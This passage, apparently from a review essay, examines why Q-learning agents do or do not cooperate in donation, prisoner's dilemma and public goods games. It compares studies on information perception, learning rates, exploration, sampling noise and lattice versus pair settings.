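Zheng, Ding and colleagues tested how what agents observe affects cooperation in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning: the impact of information perception* (2025). Two Q-learners played a donation game with b = 1 + c, and the researchers varied c (which they call b). They changed only what each agent observed, keeping the payoffs and the learning rule the same. Every Q-table had two rows. The learning rate was 0.1, the discount factor 0.9 and the exploration rate 0.01, and most measurements began after 300 million rounds.

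When each agent observed its partner's last action, cooperation was unstable even when the cost c was small. As c rose, the pair settled into mutual defection. At c = 0.2, none of the tested combinations of learning rate and discount factor produced cooperation. This fits the derivation for the neighbour-counting state, since an agent that observes only its partner is counting the cooperators among one neighbour. Zheng, Ding and colleagues similarly argue that the agents cannot form punishment-like policies because an agent's action cannot directly change its own state.

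When each agent observed its own last action, the pair did much better. Mutual cooperation was stable up to a cost of about 0.22. Between roughly 0.22 and 0.32, the pair ended in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on the initial conditions. Above that range, only mutual defection was stable.

The second view does not explain this success. Neither agent could observe the other's action, so each could repay cooperation only through the slow effect of payoffs on its Q-values. If the Q-tables were settled, defecting would be better by c in both rows. The researchers attribute the stability to an agent's tendency to cooperate right after defecting, which returns it to the row where it normally cooperates. They also found that leaving mutual defection required both agents to explore cooperation in the same round. At ε = 0.01, that happens about once in 40,000 rounds, so the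 start of cooperation depends heavily on chance.

In the remaining condition, both agents observed the last action of the same player. That player can learn that cooperation brings higher rewards, because its action determines which row of its Q-table it uses next and its partner can respond to that action. Neither agent observes the partner's last action, so the partner has no such reason to cooperate. Cooperation in these pairs emerged, broke down and formed again. The partner repeatedly exploited the observed player, which kept cooperating for a while and then began to defect.

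Even so, at c = 0.3 the uneven arrangement produced average cooperation of about 0.25, compared with 0.15 when each agent observed itself, and pairs reached full cooperation roughly ten times faster. At costs below about 0.26, average cooperation was higher when agents observed themselves. Giving one player more useful information can therefore help a pair start cooperating without making the cooperation last.

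### A lattice test with both kinds of information

If missing information were the main obstacle on a lattice, agents that observed both their own last action and the number of cooperating neighbours should do well. *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this ten-row table on a lattice of 10,000 agents. The payoffs match the running example, with b = 1.1 and c = 0.1, except that each agent adds up the payoffs from its four games. The learning rate, discount factor and exploration rate are the same as in Ku and colleagues' work.

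When every agent was a Q-learner, the cooperation level was about 0.29, well above what exploration alone would produce but far from full cooperation. Ku and colleagues' agents with three neighbours, whose tables did not record their own actions, cooperated at a similar rate, judging by their spells of cooperation and defection. The comparison is loose because the number of neighbours and the way of combining payoffs differ, but it gives no sign that recording the agent's own action makes a large difference.

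One possible reason is that learning neighbours do not respond reliably enough. In the same study, Sheng and colleagues replaced some of the learners with agents that copied the last action of a randomly chosen neighbour. With a quarter, half or three quarters replaced, overall cooperation rose above 0.5, higher than in a population of only learners or only copiers. The remaining learners still had the same ten-row table and learned from their own payoffs, but some of their neighbours now responded predictably.

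This supports part of the second view, because agents learning from their own payoffs can do well when others reciprocate. It also suggests that better observation is not enough when every neighbour is learning too. Universal defection remains stable with a ten-row table, and agents that could recognise reciprocation may rarely receive it.

### Imitation and Q-learning in a public goods game

Researchers also cite a public goods experiment as evidence that observing neighbours helps. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) placed 10,000 agents on a square lattice. Each agent starts a game with its four neighbours. Cooperators put 1 into a pool, which is multiplied by r and divided equally among the five players. A cooperator gets back r/5 of its own contribution, so it loses 1 − r/5 by contributing and earns more by defecting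 whenever r is below 5.

Each agent's table had three rows, for when cooperators were the majority, half or the minority of its four neighbours. The researchers compared these Q-learners with agents that imitate neighbours who earn more. Cooperation appeared among imitators only once r exceeded about 4.59, where the net cost of contributing is about 0.08. Among Q-learners, it appeared at an r of about 3.29, where the net cost is about 0.34.

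Imitating cooperators formed clusters, the usual sign of network reciprocity. Among Q-learners just above their threshold, at r = 3.32, cooperation started near one half and slowly declined before settling at a low level, with cooperators scattered across the lattice. A typical agent's preference for cooperation fluctuated around zero and was negative most of the time.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues explain the remaining cooperation through the row in which defectors outnumber cooperators. This row covers two situations. If all four neighbours defect, contributing earns −0.336 and defecting earns 0. If one neighbour cooperates, contributing earns 0.328 and defecting earns 0.664. On their account, defecting when one neighbour cooperates tends to bring back the situation in which none do, so agents that value future rewards learn to contribute occasionally.

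This explanation has the same difficulty as the neighbour-counting state. If an agent's defection harms its surroundings, the harm arrives later and lowers the value of both cooperating and defecting. The explanation can work only if agents' habits link what they do now to how their neighbours respond.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of information. Imitators and Q-learners differ in how they learn as well as in what they observe, and the study has no group of Q-learners that see only their own last action. The lower threshold shows that these Q-learners cooperate at a higher cost than imitators do, but the learning rule alone could explain the difference.

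### Larger tables take longer to learn

A more detailed state could supply the missing information, but an agent would then have more values to learn from the same number of rounds. Zheng and colleagues warn in their review that very detailed states can be infeasible and may contain redundant information. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) points out that even with two players, two remembered rounds have 16 possible outcomes. A strategy therefore has to specify 16 responses, compared with four for one remembered round.

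On a lattice, the number of rows grows faster. An agent that records the last action of each of the five players has 32 rows, and one that remembers two rounds has 1,024. At ε = 0.01, the agent takes the action it currently values less about once in 200 visits to a row. If it visited all 1,024 rows equally often, it would try that action about ten times per row in 2 million rounds. Ten updates at α = 0.1 would leave about 35% of the error in the starting value, even if the neighbours' behaviour stayed fixed.

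Agents visit some rows of their Q-tables far less often than others. Ku and colleagues found that states with many cooperating neighbours almost never occurred, so agents had little chance to learn the value of cooperating in them. They attribute the decline in cooperation in large neighbourhoods to this kind of incomplete learning, even though counting the cooperators among twelve neighbours requires only 13 rows.

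However, the agents may not need a detailed state. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* derives simple conditions for sustaining cooperation between two players, in which a player's cooperation rate falls by c/(nb) for each defection by its partner in the last n rounds. With b = 5, c = 1 and two remembered rounds, the rate falls by ten percentage points per defection. A count of recent defections could therefore replace much of the full history, as long as the table also records the agent's own actions.

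The size of the table is also a poor explanation for the 0.29 that Sheng and colleagues measured. With ten equally visited rows, an agent would try its less valued action about 50 times per row in 100,000 rounds. That would remove more than 99% of the starting error if its neighbours' behaviour stayed fixed, but on a lattice the neighbours are learning too, so their behaviour keeps changing.

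## Third view: the learning process misjudges cooperation

On the third view, errors in the agents' Q-values determine how much cooperation appears and how long it lasts. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) describes an idealised learner without such errors. This learner knows the rule its opponent is currently following and adopts the best response to it, whereas a Q-learner knows only what its own actions have earned so far.

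Errors in the learning process can favour either cooperation or defection. They can keep agents cooperating for a long time in the one-shot donation game, even though only defection is stable there. In the repeated game, where Win-Stay, Lose-Shift can also be stable, they can keep agents defecting when both would do better by cooperating.

### Old payoffs and changed neighbours

A Q-value is a weighted average of past evidence. At α = 0.1, the latest ten updates make up about 65% of it, and the rest comes from older updates and the starting value. Because the neighbours are learning too, some of the payoffs in the average come from games against neighbours who have since changed their behaviour. This makes the environment non-stationary, so old evidence may no longer be valid.

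The problem is worse for the action that the agent takes less often, because the agent updates only the value of the action it has just taken. An agent that favours cooperation and explores at ε = 0.01 updates its value for cooperation ten times in about ten rounds, but takes about 2,000 rounds to update its value for defection ten times. It therefore compares what cooperation earns now with what defection earned long ago.

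Such an error can last for thousands of rounds. Suppose a lattice agent observes nothing, so its table has one row, and b = 1.1, c = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Its neighbours used to defect, which left its value for defection at 0, but now they all cooperate. Unbroken cooperation is worth 10, and defecting once before returning to cooperation is worth 10.1. Each random defection moves the agent's estimate for defection a tenth of the remaining distance to 10.1, so the estimate passes 10 only after 44 of them. At one every 200 rounds, that takes about 8,800 rounds.

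The agent corrects the opposite error much faster. If it and all its neighbours defect, it updates its value for defection in almost every round, and the value falls by 1% each time. Agents therefore take longer to learn that defection pays than to learn that mutual defection doesn't.

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, show that lasting cooperation can depend on this one-sided updating. They study pairs of learners with one-row tables in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. With one-sided updates and no exploration, a pair can cooperate forever. If the agents instead updated both actions' values in every round, only mutual defection could last. In the donation game, an agent could easily work out the payoff of the action it didn't take, since defecting always earns c more than cooperating against the same move.

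Once an agent stops exploring, any error in the value of its less favoured action becomes permanent. This may be why some of Rosseau and colleagues' agents, whose exploration declined over time, were still cooperating at the end of learning.

### How defection spreads and then stops paying

Defection can spread through a neighbourhood until it no longer benefits the agents who defect. Suppose the agents in the one-row lattice all cooperate, and each has a Q-value of about 10 for cooperation.

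1. One agent's random defections finally raise its value for defection above 10. It now defects in nearly every round and earns 1.1 instead of 1.0, so this value keeps rising.
2. Each of its neighbours has lost one cooperator and earns 0.725 instead of 1.0. The neighbour's value for cooperation starts to fall towards 7.25. If its old estimate for defection is 9.5, it will switch after about 20 rounds. That estimate is out of date, because defection now earns it only 0.825.
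3. Once all four neighbours defect, the first agent earns nothing. Within about two rounds, its value for defection drops below its old value for cooperation.
4. The first agent goes back to cooperating, but against four defectors it loses 0.1 a round, so its value for cooperation falls as well. All five agents now earn less than they did at the start.

Several agents may then return to cooperation at about the same time and restart the cycle. Otherwise, their Q-values keep falling until defection permanently has the higher value.

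Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, worked out a cycle of this kind for two agents with one-row tables. They assumed a learning rate close to zero, so that each Q-value follows its average course without random jumps. Their prisoner's dilemma is a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 1 for each player. They identify four phases:

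- **Peaceful cooperation:** Both agents cooperate until random defections make defection look better to one of them.
- **Aggressive war:** That agent defects while its partner still cooperates, and both of the partner's values fall.
- **Domination:** The pair alternates between mutual cooperation and defection by one agent, and the partner's values continue to fall.
- **Rebellion:** The partner's values are now so low that defection looks better to it whatever the other agent does. It defects steadily, and the first agent's values fall in turn.

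After the rebellion, the pair either returns to cooperation or settles into permanent mutual defection. Permanent defection becomes inevitable if the agents' values fall below a threshold. With γ = 0 and ε = 0.1, this threshold is about 1.21 under Wunder and colleagues' formula, not far above the payoff of 1 for mutual defection.

In their simulation with these settings, the phases kept recurring without exactly repeating, a pattern they describe as chaotic. The two agents averaged about 2.75 and 2.45 per round, compared with 3 for full cooperation. For comparison, they also ran a learner that gradually adjusted its probability of cooperating in the direction of higher payoff, and it ended in mutual defection.

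Wunder and colleagues also found that the time spent in mutual cooperation is proportional to 1/ε, so agents that explore half as often take twice as long to discover that defection pays. As exploration becomes very rare, they spend nearly all their time cooperating. The analysis covers only two players, though the researchers saw no reason to rule out similar behaviour in larger groups.

### A tie that keeps agents cooperating

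If two agents start with identical Q-values and always switch actions together, the cycle can shrink until defection lasts only about a round. Geng and colleagues analysed this case in the one-shot donation game, also with a learning rate close to zero, and found that the values of cooperation and defection can become and stay equal while the agents cooperate most of the time. They call this a pseudo-equilibrium because neither action's value stays higher and the agents keep switching between the two.

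Take b = 2, c = 1, γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01. Both values settle at about 1.98, just below the 2 that unbroken cooperation is worth. Two processes keep them there:

- While cooperation is slightly ahead, each agent defects at random about once in 200 rounds. Defecting earns it 1 more than cooperating, so its value for defection rises by an average of 0.005α per round.
- When defection moves ahead, both agents defect and earn almost nothing. The value of defection then falls by about 0.975α per round. The value of cooperation falls by only 0.01α, because the agents rarely cooperate, so cooperation soon moves ahead again.

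One round of mutual defection cancels the rise from about 195 rounds of cooperation. Cooperation is therefore the greedy action, the one with the higher Q-value, about 99.5% of the time. With random actions included, the agents cooperate in about 99% of rounds, even though either could earn more in any round by defecting.

The pseudo-equilibrium exists only if exploration is rare enough:

ε < 1 − √(c/b)

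For b = 2 and c = 1 the limit is about 0.29, and for the running example (b = 1.1, c = 0.1) it is about 0.70. More exploration removes the pseudo-equilibrium because it makes agents update their two values at more similar rates. At ε = 0.5, for example, an agent takes its less valued action in a quarter of rounds. Its value for defection then rises quickly while the pair cooperates, and its value for cooperation falls quickly while the pair defects. Geng and colleagues show that only mutual defection remains at this exploration rate.

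### Why starting values matter

Even with little exploration, agents reach the pseudo-equilibrium only if their starting values are optimistic enough. Mutual defection is also stable. With the same numbers, defection then has a value of 0.02, which comes entirely from the partner's random cooperation.

Suppose both agents begin by defecting. Their value for defection soon falls towards 0.02, while their value for cooperation hardly changes because they rarely cooperate. If the initial value of cooperation was above 0.02, the value of defection drops below it and both agents begin to cooperate; if it was below 0.02, the value of defection stays above it and they keep defecting. This result holds when exploration is very rare. With more exploration, the value of cooperation would also change noticeably while the value of defection was falling.

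Optimistic starting values are common. Wunder and colleagues generally start each value at the highest level the payoffs allow, which they describe as standard practice because it makes agents try every action for a while. Ku and colleagues use random starting values between 0 and 1, and most of these are also optimistic. With their payoffs and discount factor, permanent mutual defection at ε = 0.01 is worth about 0.055, so more than nine in ten starting values for cooperation would be higher. Some of the cooperation on their lattice could therefore come from the starting values, although agents with several rows and several neighbours may not behave like a pair with one row each.

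The pseudo-equilibrium is also less secure than one might expect from 99% cooperation. Geng and colleagues derive it for two agents whose Q-values are always the same, so both start defecting at the same moment and immediately earn less. If one agent defected while its partner was still cooperating, it would earn b, and its Q-value for defection would rise instead of falling. The second phase of Wunder and colleagues' cycle begins this way. Real pairs explore at different times, so they may not stay at the tie.

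### The learning rate and the long run

At ordinary learning rates, each update changes a Q-value noticeably, so a series of unlucky updates can end cooperation. Xu and Zhao prove that, as exploration becomes very rare, two agents with one-row tables spend almost all their time in mutual defection if the run is long enough.

Agents leave mutual cooperation more easily than mutual defection. Random defections by one agent at a time are enough to end cooperation, because each one earns more than cooperating and raises that agent's value for defection. When both agents have settled into defection, an agent that tries cooperation alone loses c, so it has no reason to continue. Cooperation looks worthwhile only if both try it in the same round, which is far rarer than a random defection by one of them.

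This result seems to contradict that of Wunder and colleagues, who found more cooperation as exploration became rarer. The two results rest on different assumptions about the learning rate. Wunder and colleagues let it approach zero, which removes the chance steps that could end cooperation, while Xu and Zhao keep it fixed and wait as long as it takes for those steps to occur. A finite simulation can match either result, depending on how long it runs.

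In Xu and Zhao's simulations of price competition, the time to reach equilibrium grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor γ. They attribute this to inflated Q-values. When an agent explores an action, the update adds γ times the agent's best Q-value, even if the action earned little.

For example, suppose an agent with a one-row table has a value of 10 for defection and 0 for cooperation, and its neighbours have just started to defect. It tries cooperation once and loses 0.1. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, its new value for cooperation is

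0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.1 + 0.9 × 10) = 0.89

The value of cooperation has risen although cooperating was unprofitable. After more trials like this, cooperation can look like a good alternative when the value of defection starts to fall, and the agent returns to cooperating. Xu and Zhao found that pairs reached equilibrium in a reasonable time if at least one agent could not explore unprofitable actions.

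This could also explain the loss of cooperation at low discount factors on Ku and colleagues' lattice. A lower discount factor reduces the inflation, so agents may learn sooner that defection earns more reward. But it also reduces the value of any cooperation neighbours return, so the result fits the second view equally well.

The learning rate can also affect the long-run outcome. In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) studied learners with one-row tables who explore enough and then gradually stop experimenting. He derived an exact relationship between the learning rate and the payoffs that determines whether they learn to cooperate or defect. According to Xu and Zhao, his analysis sets the discount factor to zero, and mutual cooperation can be the long-run outcome under Boltzmann exploration.

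Unlike the random exploration described so far, Boltzmann exploration makes an agent less likely to try an action the further that action's value is below the best one. A cooperating agent whose value for defection is far below its value for cooperation will therefore almost never try defection, which makes it much less likely to stop cooperating.

The learning rate affects how easily agents abandon cooperation. Suppose b = 2, c = 1 and γ = 0, and two cooperating agents each value cooperation at 1 and defection at 0. At α = 1, a single random defection raises an agent's value for defection to 2, and it switches at once. At α = 0.1, the agent switches only after seven random defections, and under Boltzmann exploration the first is the least likely because the gap between the two values is widest then. But a low learning rate also makes mutual defection harder to leave, because the value of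 cooperation has to rise in small steps too. Which effect is stronger depends on the payoffs.

*The resilience of cooperation in a dilemma game* (Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues, 2017) also studies agents with one-row tables, and describes a joint condition on the payoffs and learning settings that helps them cooperate. In Xu and Zhao's price simulations with a discount factor of 0.75, the time to equilibrium rose, fell sharply, and then rose again as the learning rate was lowered. A result obtained at a learning rate of 0.1 may therefore not hold at 0.05 or 0.2.

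### How sampling noise can help cooperation

Chance can also move agents from defection to cooperation, and they may stay there if cooperation is stable. The influence of chance depends on the batch size B, the number of rounds that Geng and colleagues' agents average over for each update. The random error in an update is proportional to 1/√B, so a batch of 64 rounds has about half the error of a batch of 16.

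To measure the effect, Geng and colleagues used a Stag Hunt, a game in which a player's best response is to match the other player's action. The payoffs were R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. A learner that started out defecting played against a copy of itself. It soon moved to cooperation with small batches but stayed in defection with large ones.

This happens because, in rare rounds, both players try cooperation at random. In a defecting pair, a player that tries cooperation usually earns 0, less than the 1 it earns by defecting, but it earns 4 if its partner happens to try cooperation too. One such round can make cooperation look better than defection in a small batch, but it has little effect on the average in a large one.

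For large batches and rare exploration, Geng and colleagues find that the rates of switching depend mainly on these factors:

From defection to cooperation: exp[ −B(P − S)² / (α(R − S)²) ]

From cooperation to defection: exp[ −B(R − T)² / (α(T − P)²) ]

With these payoffs and α = 0.1, the factor is exp(−0.625B) for leaving defection and exp(−40B) for leaving cooperation. Larger batches make both switches rarer, but leaving cooperation is always much rarer than leaving defection. The learner therefore spends most of its time cooperating in the long run, although with large batches it may take an extremely long time to start.

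The repeated donation game has a stable cooperative outcome that noise can lead agents to, but the one-shot game has none. According to Geng and colleagues, sampling noise caused their agents to switch from constant defection to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift in the repeated game.

In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) separated the effect of noise from that of stability in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents remember one round. Only one of the three strategies that can be stable in this game supports cooperation robustly. They first removed the noise by following the agents' average course of learning, and found that at most about 40–50% of starting points led to this strategy. They then included the noise by simulating learning from batches of limited size. They conclude that cooperation depends primarily on random fluctuations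 in learning, but also on a high discount factor, little exploration and a small learning rate.

*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) reports that exploration also promotes cooperation in games where players' actions change the conditions they face next. More exploration removes the pseudo-equilibrium in the one-shot game, but that result does not extend to every social dilemma.

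For lattice agents, the benefit of noise should depend on what they can observe. With a neighbour-counting state, Q-values favour defection once they settle, so noise can produce only temporary cooperation. Agents that also observe their own last action could in principle cooperate stably, but Sheng and colleagues' populations of such learners stayed far from full cooperation. The random steps that help a pair escape defection may be too small or too poorly coordinated to help a whole lattice escape it.

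## Fourth view: own payoffs can be enough

Two Q-learners can cooperate in most rounds, for millions of rounds, while each learns only from its own payoff. Researchers have shown this in simulations and proved it for one special case. Local reward alone therefore does not explain why a lattice falls short of full cooperation. The explanation must also involve some difference between a lattice and a pair.

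### Learning settings that let a pair cooperate

Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, had two agents play a donation game with b = 1.2 and c = 0.2. Each agent kept its own Q-table and observed both players' last actions, so its table had four rows. All Q-values started near zero. The researchers varied the learning rate and the discount factor, ran each combination 50 times and discarded the first 4 million rounds. They describe four combinations in detail:

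| α | γ | What the pair did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Cooperated in most rounds, both following Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Switched between long spells of cooperation and defection |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Almost always defected |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Mostly defected, with some rounds of mutual cooperation |

The first row has the same learning rate, discount factor and exploration rate (0.01) that Ku and colleagues gave their lattice agents, but the cost of cooperating was twice as high. Therefore, neither these learning settings nor learning from one's own payoff prevents cooperation.

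At α = 0.5, agents punished defection less reliably. They often kept cooperating after a partner defected, which let the partner alternate between cooperation and defection. The alternating agent averages 1.1 per round and its tolerant partner 0.4. Ding and colleagues regard such tolerance as an early sign that cooperation is about to fail.

They attribute the harm from a high learning rate to unpredictability. When α is high, a few unusual payoffs can change an agent's strategy, so its partner cannot rely on any particular response to cooperation or defection. Always defecting is then the partner's safest choice.

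The fourth row needs a different explanation. With these payoffs, Grim Trigger is stable only if γ is above about 0.17, and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift only if γ is above 0.2. Neither is stable at γ = 0.1, so the remaining cooperation probably comes from errors in the Q-values, as in the third view.

Ding and colleagues also derived a formula for the highest learning rate at which cooperation stays high. When b − c = 1, as it does here, the limit is

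α = c / (b − γ²)

At γ = 0.9 this gives about 0.51, close to where cooperation broke down in the simulations. But the researchers compared the formula with their map of learning settings only at c = 0.2, and the formula is unlikely to hold in general. It implies that a higher cost lets cooperation survive at higher learning rates, but in their simulations mutual cooperation became rarer as the cost rose.

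The cooperation in the first row does not seem to depend on too little exploration, unlike the pseudo-equilibrium in the one-shot game. The researchers let pairs learn for 200 million rounds and then switched exploration off. At low costs, pairs cooperated more while they were still exploring than afterwards.

Cooperation also depended on what the agents observed. Zheng, Ding and colleagues studied similar pairs in which each agent saw only its partner's last action, and these pairs did not cooperate at this cost.

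### Starting from mutual defection

A pair that already cooperates may be able to continue, but this does not explain how the cooperation began. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove that a Q-learner can move from always defecting to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. They call this collusion because they wanted to know whether sellers' pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without an agreement.

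The proof makes these assumptions:

- **One table:** The agent plays a copy of itself, and both copies choose from the same Q-table. This is called self-play.
- **Memory:** The agent observes both players' last actions.
- **Patience:** The discount factor is high enough for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift to be stable.
- **Starting point:** Both copies have just defected, and the table favours defection in every row.
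- **Optimism:** The starting values for cooperation are fairly high, within limits that depend on the payoffs and γ.

In the simplest version of the proof, the agent never explores. With the running example's payoffs (b = 1.1, c = 0.1) and γ = 0.9, learning proceeds as follows:

1. Both copies defect and earn nothing, so the value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards 0. The value of cooperating in that row started between 0 and 4.74, so it eventually becomes the higher of the two. Both copies then cooperate in the same round.
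2. The table still favours defection after mutual cooperation, so the copies defect in the next round. They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation moves towards 4.74, which is the discounted return from alternating in this way.
3. The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation started between 4.74 and 10. Once the value of defecting falls below it, both copies cooperate every round, and the value of cooperating rises towards 10.

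If the starting value in step 3 had been below 4.74, the copies could have gone on alternating forever.

Because both copies use the same table and never explore, they always choose the same action. They never see a round in which only one of them cooperated, so they never learn to punish defection. The final strategy punishes defection only because the table favoured defection in the rows for such rounds from the start. Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to agents that explore, provided exploration and the learning rate are low enough. They also observed similar behaviour in experiments with neural networks.

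Self-play removes the main obstacle to leaving mutual defection, because neither copy has to cooperate alone. Two agents with separate tables would usually switch at different times, so one would have to cooperate alone. In simulations by Ding and colleagues, agents with separate tables and low starting values can still learn to cooperate, so some of the proof's assumptions are stricter than a pair needs in practice.

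Geng and colleagues' pairs also started from Q-tables that favoured defection, but their high early exploration gave them many chances to learn the payoff from mutual cooperation. At 100% exploration, both agents cooperate in a quarter of all rounds, compared with about one in 40,000 for a defecting pair at ε = 0.01.

According to the researchers' formula, with the payoffs and discount factor in those runs, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is stable only when exploration is below about 44%. By the end of the runs, when exploration had fallen to 1%, it was the only stable cooperative strategy. So gradually reducing exploration gave the agents varied experience first and a stable way to cooperate later. Lattice agents that explore at 1% from the start don't have that early period of frequent joint cooperation.

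### Q-learners compared with people

Pairs often fail to cooperate even when a cooperative strategy is stable. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every version, T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48, and the discount factor was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. For people, the discount factor was the probability that the game would continue for another round.

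The Q-learners observed both players' last actions and kept the same partner throughout. Exploration began at 100% and declined steadily. Each pair trained until neither agent's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds, up to a maximum of a billion rounds. The pair then played 1,000 more rounds without learning. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each version. The human data came from earlier experiments and from new sessions with 240 participants.

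People cooperated more than Q-learners with the standard learning settings in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The Q-learners' average cooperation rate never exceeded 60%, while people reached about 90% in some versions.

The version with R = 40 and γ = 0.75 is the most informative. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is stable there, because it needs a discount factor of only about 0.67. Yet the Q-learners cooperated in 0.35% of rounds, compared with about 60% for people. Even with a fixed partner, a memory of both players' actions and very long training, the agents did not learn a stable cooperative strategy that was available to them.

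Kasberger and colleagues then increased exploration so that an agent would try each table entry about 1,000 times by chance alone, instead of 20. At γ = 0.95, this raised the Q-learners' cooperation by about 29 percentage points when R was 40 and 31 points when R was 48, which put them slightly ahead of people. It lowered their cooperation by about 30 points when R was 32.

This may be because Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is never stable at R = 32, where an agent gains 18 from a single defection and loses only 7 in the round of punishment. Some of the original cooperation there may have come from incomplete learning. But instability doesn't explain why more exploration also lowered cooperation by about 20 points at R = 40 and γ = 0.9, where the strategy is stable.

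The strategies the agents learned help explain why their average stayed below 60%. Some pairs learned Win-Stay, Lose-Shift or Tit-for-Tat, but others learned to cooperate only after both players had defected. Two agents with this last strategy cooperate every second round. Bertrand and colleagues' agent follows the same strategy in step 2 of the proof, so some of these pairs seem to have stopped partway to full cooperation.

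Kasberger and colleagues also tested learners that changed partners between games. In larger groups, the alternating strategy disappeared and Grim Trigger became common, but people still cooperated more than the learners did. Learners can therefore learn to reciprocate without a permanent partner. However, each agent still faced only one opponent at a time and could respond to that opponent alone.

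### An early study of many networks

Wang, Szalay and colleagues (2007) reported in *Learning and innovative elements of strategy adoption rules expand cooperative network topologies* that Q-learners cooperated at similar levels on a wide variety of networks. They used a strict prisoner's dilemma, with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T between 3 and 6. This seems to be the evidence closest to the lattice.

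The researchers compared Q-learners with agents that copied their most successful neighbour. Among the copiers, cooperation was negligible once T exceeded 4.5, and at lower values of T it depended heavily on the network. In one example, moving 37 of 900 links completely changed the amount of cooperation and where it occurred. Among Q-learners, cooperation was similar on scale-free networks and on small-world networks, which have mostly local links and a few long-range ones. Their cooperation also stayed fairly steady as T rose.

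"Stable" here means that the cooperation level varied little between networks and payoffs, not that cooperation was complete or would last indefinitely. Each run had 5,000 rounds, and Wang and colleagues measured cooperation over the last ten. When T was below about 3.8, the Q-learners cooperated less than agents that copied neighbours based on long-term payoffs, with occasional random errors.

The Q-learners' reward was their own payoff, averaged over all their neighbours. Unlike the copiers, they did not use their neighbours' payoffs. It is less clear what they observed, because Wang and colleagues describe the neighbours as an agent's environment, but in their equations an agent's state is its own choice to cooperate or defect. The Q-table therefore most likely had two rows, one for each action the agent could have taken last.

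Agents with such a table cannot reciprocate, so the learning procedure is a more likely explanation for their cooperation.

The agents used Boltzmann exploration, in which a number called the temperature controls how random their choices are. It started at 10,000, which makes choices almost completely random, and the researchers divided it by the round number t in each round until it reached 0.001. This description has two possible readings:

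- If they divided the previous round's temperature each time, it reached 0.001 by round 11. The agents then settled on their choices after only a few nearly random rounds.
- If they divided the starting temperature each time, it was still 2 at round 5,000. An agent that valued defection 0.8 more than cooperation would still cooperate in about 40% of rounds.

In either case, random choices could produce partial cooperation that depends little on the network. The learning rate would help preserve the effects of chance early on, because it fell each time an agent updated an entry. After 1,000 updates to an entry, new evidence had a weight of only about 0.001. The discount factor of 0.5 also gave later payoffs little weight.

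The study therefore shows that Q-learners can maintain some cooperation on many networks for 5,000 rounds, but not that they learned to cooperate because it earned them higher payoffs.

### From one partner to four neighbours

The table below compares the conditions in these studies with those on Ku and colleagues' lattice.

| Study | Opponents | What an agent observes | Discount factor | Exploration |
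|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | One | Both players' last actions | 0.9 in the most cooperative example | Mostly 1% |
| Bertrand and colleagues | A copy with the same table | Both players' last actions | High enough for a stable cooperative strategy | None or low |
| Geng and colleagues, repeated game | One | Both players' last actions | 0.999 | Falls from 100% to 1% |
| Kasberger and colleagues, main experiment | One | Both players' last actions | 0.5 to 0.95 | Falls from 100% towards zero |
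| Wang and colleagues | All neighbours | Probably its own last action | 0.5 | Falls quickly from fully random |
| Ku and colleagues | Four neighbours | How many neighbours cooperated | 0.9 | 1% |

The lattice agents value the future as much as the cooperative pairs in the first row. Neither group learned through self-play, since Ding and colleagues' agents had separate Q-tables. Training time is unlikely to be the main difference, because Ku and colleagues ran their lattice for 2 million rounds, and some of Kasberger and colleagues' pairs failed to cooperate after at least 100 million.

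Two differences remain. A lattice agent with a neighbour-counting state does not record its own last action, and it plays the same action against all four neighbours. A larger table could fix only the first difference.

Between two agents, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift restores cooperation after one round of mutual defection. One way to extend the strategy to a lattice is to have each agent cooperate only if it and its four neighbours all chose the same action in the last round. If every agent follows this rule and all are cooperating when one defects at random, the next four rounds have 5, 12, 25 and 28 defectors, assuming no further exploration.

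The defection spreads because punishing one neighbour also harms three others, who then respond. Among 2,500 cooperating agents with ε = 0.01, about 12 defect at random each round, so the lattice would have no time to recover. A more forgiving rule might contain the damage, but it would also punish deliberate defection less. Agents that could choose their partners could instead avoid a defector without harming anyone else.

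Own payoffs can support cooperation on a network if the consequences of defection do not depend on neighbours' strategies. Geng and colleagues simulated 105 agents playing a public goods game in overlapping groups. The game multiplied contributions of 1 by 2.8 when a group's environment was rich and by 1.2 when it was poor. The more members of a group defected, the more likely its environment was to become poor, and it recovered only after a round in which all of them cooperated.

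In a group of three cooperators in the rich environment, an agent that defects gains about 0.07 at once. But it has a one-in-three chance of making the environment poor for the next round, which lowers its expected later payoff by about 0.53. Cooperation is therefore the better choice even for an agent that maximizes only its own payoff. In the simulations, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew. A lattice agent and its four neighbours make a group of five. In a group of that size, a defector would gain 0.44 at once and lose only 0.32 in expected later payoff, so full cooperation would not be stable.

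## Is the early, partial cooperation learned?

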